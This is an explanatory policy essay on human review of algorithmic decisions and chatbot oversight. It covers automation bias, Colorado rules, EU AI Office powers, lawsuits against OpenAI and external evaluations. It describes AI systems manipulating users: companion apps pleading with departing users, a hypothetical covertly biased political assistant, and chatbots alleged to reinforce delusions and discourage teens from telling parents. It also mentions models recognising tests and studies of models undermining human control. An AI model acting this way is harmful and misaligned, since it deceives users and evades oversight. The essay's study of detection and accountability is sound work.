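The state's attorney general has spent much of 2026 writing detailed rules. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required a reviewer who had not made the original decision and, where feasible, did not work under the person who had. Managers could not steer the reviewer or retaliate against them. The company had to suspend the decision during the review where possible, reply within 45 days and record what evidence the reviewer had, when they looked at it and why they reached their conclusion. It also had to prove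 any claim that a review was commercially unreasonable. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing.

Two examples in that draft show how much depends on the type of review. In one, a landlord's software recommends against renewing a lease because of past violations, although an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the software again would be useless because the software doesn't have that information, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In the other, a shop refuses someone a credit card, and the reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the cut-off. This kind of review catches malfunctions but not bad rules, such as Robodebt's income averaging.

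Businesses objected to the detail in the draft rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft still went beyond the statute, which he said required only a trained reviewer with authority to override. The statute also has requirements on evidence, information and not defaulting to the output. But some of the draft rules did go further than the statute. In August, for instance, the department proposed barring any automated decision-making technology from assisting in a review, which might have ruled out a separate tool that finds a missing payslip.

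According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. If an employer looks at a candidate's score before or while deciding, the state now presumes that the score materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree.

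Crenshaw had criticized an earlier version of this presumption, which applied when the decision matched the output, because a careful recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool would look as if they had merely followed it. The objection is fair, but recruiters could address it by recording their own assessment before they see the score, which would also make them less likely to follow the score blindly.

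### Automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to check less for themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. It causes people to overlook problems because the machine gave no warning, or to follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Green cites, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid missed a problem, its users responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Both groups had instruments that showed the correct information.

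Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray found over-reliance in real police work when they observed six trials of live facial recognition in London. The system produced 42 matches with people on a watchlist. The officers' review had some value, because they rejected 16 of these matches. But they judged the other 26 credible, and of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person.

The obvious remedies for overreliance on algorithms have a poor record. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. In other experiments, explanations of an algorithm's advice made people trust the advice more, even when it was wrong. A score can also change what reviewers consider. In simulated court cases, judges, law students and other volunteers who were given a risk assessment put more weight on risk and less on other considerations.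 Similarly, a caseworker who sees a fraud score first may pay less attention to the hardship an investigation would cause.

This evidence predates the language models now in use, and many of the experiments involved volunteers rather than experienced officials, so the figures do not apply directly to a caseworker in 2026. But the problem has probably not gone away, because a modern system that writes a fluent justification for each flag gives the reviewer another reason to trust it.

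### Selective override

Some reviewers override the system often but in the wrong cases. In several US jurisdictions, judges receive a risk score and a recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. Green cites studies in which judges often detained people whom the system had recommended releasing. In using their discretion, judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

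The override rate is a risky measure of a reviewer's independence. Some official guidance treats near-constant agreement with the system as a sign that the process is automated in practice. That is a reasonable warning, but judges who override the system mostly to detain Black defendants would easily pass such a test.

There is also evidence in favour of oversight. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child neglect and abuse see a score estimating the risk to the child, then decide whether to start an investigation. The system miscalculated some scores because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones, and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. This held even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

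The errors were not part of a controlled experiment, and staff did not catch all of them. But the study's advantage over most laboratory work is that experienced people were making real decisions. They also had information that the model lacked, such as what the caller had just told them. This probably explains much of the difference from London, where officers had little more than two images of a face to compare. Oversight seems to work better when reviewers have a separate source of evidence than when they only look harder at the machine's answer.

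### The case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted only decisions made "solely" by machine, others required officials to keep their discretion, and the most demanding called for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require of them.

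The more original part of the argument is that rules requiring human oversight also affect legislators and agencies. Legislators who believe a caseworker will catch the errors become more willing to allow a bad algorithm. The rules are meant to protect claimants, but they let the agency that chose the model, the cut-off and the caseload blame the caseworker when something goes wrong.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on the judges' discretion and required that they receive a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and needs a better safeguard than discretion if it does.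 That isn't quite fair to the court, since a score could legitimately affect some sentences and not this one. But a judge can't tell from a list of warnings whether a particular score is wrong.

Green doesn't want to remove human reviewers, but would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for a serious decision. The justification would have to include evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have to be able to review and approve it. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

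A new system has no track record, so a strict demand for evidence could leave claimants with the existing caseworkers, whose mistakes nobody has measured. The city could test the system in a limited trial, giving the score to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and rechecking both groups' decisions before any claimant loses money. If the reviewers with the score did no better, the city would have no good reason to buy the system.

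### What review can do for 5,850 people

A worked example shows how much the quality of review matters. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and that a score flags 90% of them, along with 5% of the honest claimants:

fraudsters flagged: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

honest people flagged: 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950

total flagged: 900 + 4,950 = 5,850

About 85% of the people flagged are innocent, even though the score looks accurate, because honest claimants are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces far more flags than fraud does. If reviewers clear 30% of the innocent people flagged, 3,465 still face an investigation.

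The table compares this with a quicker review and a more thorough one. The clearance rates are assumptions, and all three rows are calculated as if reviewers never clear a fraudster by mistake.

| What the reviewer does | Time per file | Total hours | Innocent people cleared | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the score and a summary | 2 minutes | 195 | 10% | 4,455 |
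| Reads the file | 10 minutes | 975 | 30% | 3,465 |
| Reads the file, checks payslips and calls the claimant | 1 hour | 5,850 | 80% | 990 |

The most thorough review would take the work of about four employees each year. The payslips and the phone call improve the review because they are independent of the score. Even with an hour per case, a reviewer who relied on the same faulty database as the model would probably repeat its mistake. Slightly more than half of the people still flagged after the most thorough review would be innocent, so the city shouldn't treat a reviewed flag as proof of guilt or suspend anyone's payments because of it.

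The city also has to find out how good its reviewers are, and the override rate won't tell it. A reviewer who cleared 30% of all flagged files by lottery would clear 1,485 innocent people, exactly as many as the reviewer in the middle row, but would also clear 270 fraudsters. The lottery has an override rate of 30%. The genuine reviewer, who clears no fraudsters, has a lower one:

1,485 ÷ 5,850 ≈ 25%

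To tell the two apart, a second team could recheck a random sample of both cleared and upheld files without knowing the first reviewer's answer. With the ten-minute review, about 159 of every 200 upheld files would belong to innocent people. The city could also mix in old cases with known answers without telling reviewers, and compare results between groups of claimants to detect selective override.

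Sometimes the money is better spent on improving the score than on reviewing its flags. If the developer could reduce false flags from 5% to 2% of honest claimants without missing more fraud, only 1,980 innocent people would be flagged before any review, fewer than remain flagged after ten-minute reviews under the original score. Reviewers with the same 975 hours could also spend twice as long on each file. The city would still have to check some unflagged claims at random to find any of the 100 fraudsters the score missed, because reviewers see only flagged files.

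### Overseeing conversations

People can't approve each of a chatbot's replies before it is sent. If a service had 100 million conversations a day and a person spent one minute on each, it would need more than 200,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Users would have to wait for every reply, and strangers would read their private messages.

Even with unlimited staff, reviewing replies one at a time wouldn't solve the problem, because there is usually no single decision to approve. A user may become dependent on an AI companion over several months of replies that each look kind. If an assistant has been instructed to argue against whatever the user believes, the fault lies in that instruction, and a reviewer who only saw the assistant mention one drawback of a basic income would have no reason to object, since a fair assistant might say the same.

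A person can approve a chatbot's instructions. After Grok made claims about a "white genocide", xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A company could require a second employee to sign off any change that affects political subjects, and keep a record of who asked for it and why. These steps would prevent one employee from acting alone and would leave evidence, though they would not stop a company whose managers want the bias.

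Companies can also set limits on a companion app in advance, so that one human decision covers every later conversation. For instance, they can test each new version with simulated farewells and delay its release if the characters still plead with the user to stay.

Tests before release will miss some problems, so staff also need to sample real conversations. The rarer the problem, the larger the sample they need. On the five apps where De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells, a sample of 100 goodbyes would include about 37 manipulative ones. The covert assistant mentioned a basic income in 3.4% of its conversations, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 34 mentions, perhaps enough to notice that it always took the opposite side to the user.

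Rare harms need much larger samples. At the rate of 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found for severe potential to distort beliefs, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has nearly an even chance of containing no such case. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample size *n* must satisfy:

1 − (1 − 0.00076)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

This gives about 3,940 conversations. Sampling more heavily from risky subjects, such as relationships, would find problems sooner. A language model can do the first reading and protect users' privacy to some extent, but the people who check its results will also be prone to automation bias. They should also read some conversations that the model labelled harmless.

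Sampling comes too late for a user who is in danger now. All the state companion laws require a crisis procedure. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act also requires operators to report every year to the attorney general, who can ask for figures on how well their safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft defined repeated or severe signs of crisis as those that recur across a user's conversations or indicate a heightened risk under a scientifically validated method, such as an established suicide-screening questionnaire.

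As with fraud detection, most alerts from a crisis detector can be false because real cases are rare. If one in 300 conversations shows signs of severe vulnerability, as in the Claude study, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 300 correct alerts and nearly 5,000 false ones per 100,000 conversations. False alerts hardly matter if the chatbot only shows a helpline number, because reading it takes the user a moment. They matter much more if the operator contacts a parent or the police, since a false alert could expose a teenager's private life to an abusive father.

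An operator should offer the user help even on weak evidence, but have a trained reviewer read the conversation before contacting anyone else, as long as the reviewer can do so within minutes. Contacting a parent is a single decision about a single user, so the reviewer can read the conversation itself instead of relying on the detector's score.

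## Who checks, and how abuse is detected

Sampling conversations and approving instructions help only if a company wants to find problems. A company that has secretly told its assistant to argue against a basic income already knows what it has done, and one that earns more from longer chats may prefer not to learn how its characters respond when users say goodbye. In such cases, someone outside the company has to notice and prove the problem.

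### Why outsiders see so little

A misleading newspaper advert looks the same to every reader, so a competitor or regulator can keep a copy. But chatbot users see only their own conversations, so a man whose AI companion begs him to stay can't tell whether it does this to everyone or only to people who seem lonely.

Some influence can be detected only in aggregate data from many people. Velez and colleagues could measure the effect of their hidden instruction because they had written it, included a comparison group whose assistant lacked it, and surveyed thousands of people. An outsider can do none of this with a commercial assistant. Users of the version with the hidden instruction found it slightly more biased, but a regulator would struggle to distinguish this small difference from the usual complaints about biased chatbots.

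Evidence of abuse can disappear quickly. A company can rewrite an assistant's instructions in a minute, so a journalist who gets a strange answer on Monday may be unable to reproduce it on Wednesday. Giving the authorities a copy of every conversation would preserve the evidence but expose what people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages.

A city's fraud score is easier to investigate than a companion app, because one office holds all the scores and freedom of information laws apply to that office but not to the app's maker. Lighthouse Reports used such laws to obtain Rotterdam's model.

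### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table lists the main evidence about a chatbot. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts and their edit history | What the operator told the system to do, and when | Doesn't reveal behaviour learned in training |
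| Conversation logs | What the system wrote to users, and how often | Private, and the company may have deleted them |
| Internal experiments | How a feature affected users, and that the company knew | The company may never have run any |
| Engagement targets and training rewards | What the company was trying to increase | A motive doesn't prove an effect |
| Test accounts | Behaviour that other people can reproduce | Real users may get different treatment |
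| Complaints | That some users noticed a problem | People rarely complain about influence they enjoy |

The best evidence is often the company's own experiment. App makers commonly show two versions of a feature to randomly chosen users and keep the one that performs better. If a company tested two chatbot replies to users who say goodbye, found that pleading with them to stay kept them longer, and then used that reply for everyone, its records prove that the pleading worked and that the company knew it.

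An inspector can't rule out abuse by reading the system prompt alone, because developers can also train a bias into a model with one-sided examples. To detect that, the inspector would have to examine the training data or compare the model with an earlier version.

Anyone can open a test account, and for common behaviour a few are enough. On Chai, 13.5% of replies to a goodbye were manipulative, so the chance of seeing at least one in 20 test goodbyes is:

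1 − (1 − 0.135)²⁰ ≈ 94%

Test accounts are less useful for detecting behaviour that depends on a user's history. An AI companion that pleads only after six months of daily conversations would pass a test that lasts an afternoon.

### Who supervises what in the EU

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet EU rules, enforce most of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office is the main other enforcer. The amendments that expanded its role entered into force on 27 July 2026 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*), and its new powers have applied since 2 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*).

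The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole charge of any system that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group. The Office also has sole charge of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. National authorities keep charge of some systems built on a company's own model, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts, and some systems from police forces and financial institutions. They don't include systems intended to influence elections.

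| System | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Assistant whose developer also made the model | AI Office |
| Assistant that a separate company builds on that model | National authority |
| Companion app that uses another company's model | National authority |
| Chatbot inside a very large social network | AI Office |
| City's fraud score | National authority |

Which supervisor is responsible for an AI system depends on who owns the model, not on how dangerous the system is. Two identical companion apps could have different supervisors because one company trained its own model and the other uses another company's.

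Data protection authorities have separate powers under the GDPR when a system uses personal data. They can demand information, carry out audits and order an organisation to stop using the data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority. An equality commission that suspected a city's fraud score of penalising single mothers could get the test results this way without supervising the city itself.

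The AI Office's own powers are extensive. Its officials can enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal records, although national law may require a judge's permission first. They can order a company to preserve evidence and explain how its system works. A company may ignore a simple request for information, but not a formal decision. If it refuses to comply with the decision, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is:

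€10 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €1.4 million a day

Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice for assessing whether developers of general-purpose models comply. If those fail, it can demand access to a model, require changes or, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn. A dialogue suits a company that has misread the law, but it gives a dishonest company time to delete evidence, such as a system prompt. If the AI Office suspects concealment, it should order the company to preserve its records before starting a dialogue.

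### Manipulation in the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

The code defines the risk as enabling someone to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, and the secret policy instruction fits that description well.

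Signatories must test for this risk, decide whether it is acceptable and report to the AI Office before anyone has been harmed. This makes the code more useful for prevention than Article 5, which has a threshold of significant harm. Signatories must also report within 15 days if they find or reasonably suspect that their model was involved in serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

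The definition fits companion apps less well. A character that makes one widow dependent on it isn't targeting a population, though the code lists public mental health among the broader risks companies should consider. The code also lets developers skip outside testing if a new model is as safe as one they have already assessed. This exemption needs care for manipulation, because instructions and post-training can make a model much more persuasive without making it more capable in general. The code asks companies to consider known differences in a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but companies have to look for these differences to know about them.

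### Lawsuits in the United States

The US has no equivalent of the AI Office. State attorneys general rely on consumer protection laws instead. A group of them served a subpoena on OpenAI on 12 June 2026, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. Florida had already sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, because Florida law can hold executives liable if they directed or knowingly permitted deception. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten claims in the suit.

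On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust. The states allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports Arizona's further allegation that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

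OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. It also wants rules for the whole industry, not just one company. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before then. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media says that some of its protections don't work as intended.

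The states claim that ChatGPT harmed teenagers and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. To prove harm, a state has to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a teenager's life. For the deception claim, it can compare OpenAI's advertising with its internal records. The Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* puts the deception claim in its title. That claim is also less exposed to free-speech objections, because the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising.

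Lawsuits can expose internal documents, because American courts let each side demand relevant records from the other. They can also change products. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement that covered claims by nearly every state. But a company that settles early may never have to make its documents public, and the promised safeguards bind only that company. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI have the same limits, and each depends on a person or family who noticed the harm and could connect it to the chatbot.

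### How developers test for manipulation

Of the three leading American developers, Google DeepMind has published the most direct test for harmful manipulation. Its policy on severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company used the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues to test Gemini 3 Pro for this risk.

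Those experiments are expensive because they need thousands of human volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues argue that cheaper tests with simulated users can't replace them, because manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind. Simulations can still show which tactics a model uses, which is enough to enforce a rule against pleading.

The company, however, decides what the results mean. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the version of the framework published in April 2026, describes that version as an improvement on earlier ones but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. A threshold of severe harm would also not cover an AI companion that wastes a few minutes of every user's evening.

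In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and said it would rely on other measures, such as limiting the use of its products for political campaigning. It still runs internal tests for manipulation, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project to review how well they work.

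Anthropic's published work focuses more on everyday conversations. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported on the model's sycophancy and tendency to encourage delusions. Sharma and colleagues then looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real Claude conversations. This approach is better suited to finding flattery and dependence, while DeepMind's is better at measuring what a model could do for someone who wanted to manipulate people.

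None of these tests would detect an instruction that an operator adds after release. Testing the model alone shows how persuasive it can be, but an investigator also needs to know what it has been told to argue in the product people use.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this access is too limited. Many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that someone is testing it.

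The code of practice sets a higher standard. Evaluators should get the system prompt, relevant training data, earlier test results and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test conversations without permission, which makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass the tests. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

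In November 2026 OpenAI went further by letting the organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. It also has the right to explain publicly what limited its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

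Critics say this is less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but points out that Altman had pledged the same access an employee has. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar objections from safety researchers. Anthropic had pledged employee-level access before Altman did, and Apollo Research had itself argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires it.

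Apollo's right to describe the limits of its evaluation is worth copying. If evaluators find no manipulation but can't reveal that the company withheld some records, the public will trust the result more than it should. The independent audits that California requires for children's chatbots have a related weakness because the reports are confidential.

Evaluators invited into a company could find a hidden instruction if their agreement let them read the prompts in use. But a company with something to hide could leave those prompts out of the agreement, so an authority with the power to inspect is still necessary.

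### Investigating the secret instruction

Suppose an EU country will vote on a basic income in ten weeks, and a large AI developer has secretly instructed its assistant to argue against it. The first sign might be a few complaints, a tip from an employee, or a journalist noticing that the assistant keeps bringing up the cost of a basic income.

The journalist could ask the assistant 500 questions about jobs and taxes, and put the same questions to the underlying model through the developer's programming interface, which lets customers use the model without the assistant's system prompt. Imagine that the assistant criticises a basic income in 60 answers and the bare model in 10:

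60 ÷ 500 = 12%

10 ÷ 500 = 2%

Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. But the developer might reply that the assistant runs on a newer version of the model, or that its prompt merely asks for attention to public spending. The journalist could check the second explanation by testing other expensive policies. If the assistant were equally critical of new railways, that explanation would be more plausible. The test could also miss an instruction that applied only to long-standing users in the country that is voting.

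The AI Office would be in charge of the case because the same developer made both the model and the assistant. Anyone can complain to the AI Office directly, and it can also act on its own initiative. If voters complain to their national authority instead, that authority can ask the AI Office to step in, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and the vote would be over by then. If a separate company had built the assistant on a rented model, the national authority could have started work at once.

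The AI Office should first order the developer to preserve its prompts, logs and internal messages. The prompt's edit history might show who added the instruction and who approved it. If someone deleted the history before the order arrived, investigators would have to rely on backups, logs and staff interviews. If the developer had trained the bias into the model, investigators would need the training data and perhaps help from outside experts, whom the AI Office may appoint. The developer might also blame a rogue employee, as xAI did over Grok. Records of who can change the prompt, and of how soon managers noticed the change, would help test that excuse.

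Even a signed instruction might not prove a violation. Article 5 requires significant harm or the likelihood of it, which is hard to show for a small shift in political opinion. The rules for high-risk election systems don't apply until December 2027. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation, and the AI Office could argue that the developer had failed to do so. The developer would answer that this duty concerns the model, not one product's prompt.

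Other authorities might have a stronger case. The GDPR's limits on using political opinions would help only if the assistant had tailored its argument to each user, and the rules on political advertising would help only if a campaign group had paid for the instruction. In the US, an attorney general could argue that the company had deceived its customers if it had advertised the assistant as impartial, without proving that anyone's vote changed. The AI Office can use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so the other European authorities might have to gather some of the evidence again.

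If the AI Office established a violation, it could fine the developer and order it to remove the instruction. It could also accept a binding promise, for example to publish the assistant's system prompt and let an outside auditor check every change, and reopen the case if the developer broke that promise. It has to publish such decisions and name the company. None of this would reverse the referendum, so telling users before the vote that their assistant had been arguing for one side would help them more than a fine two years later.
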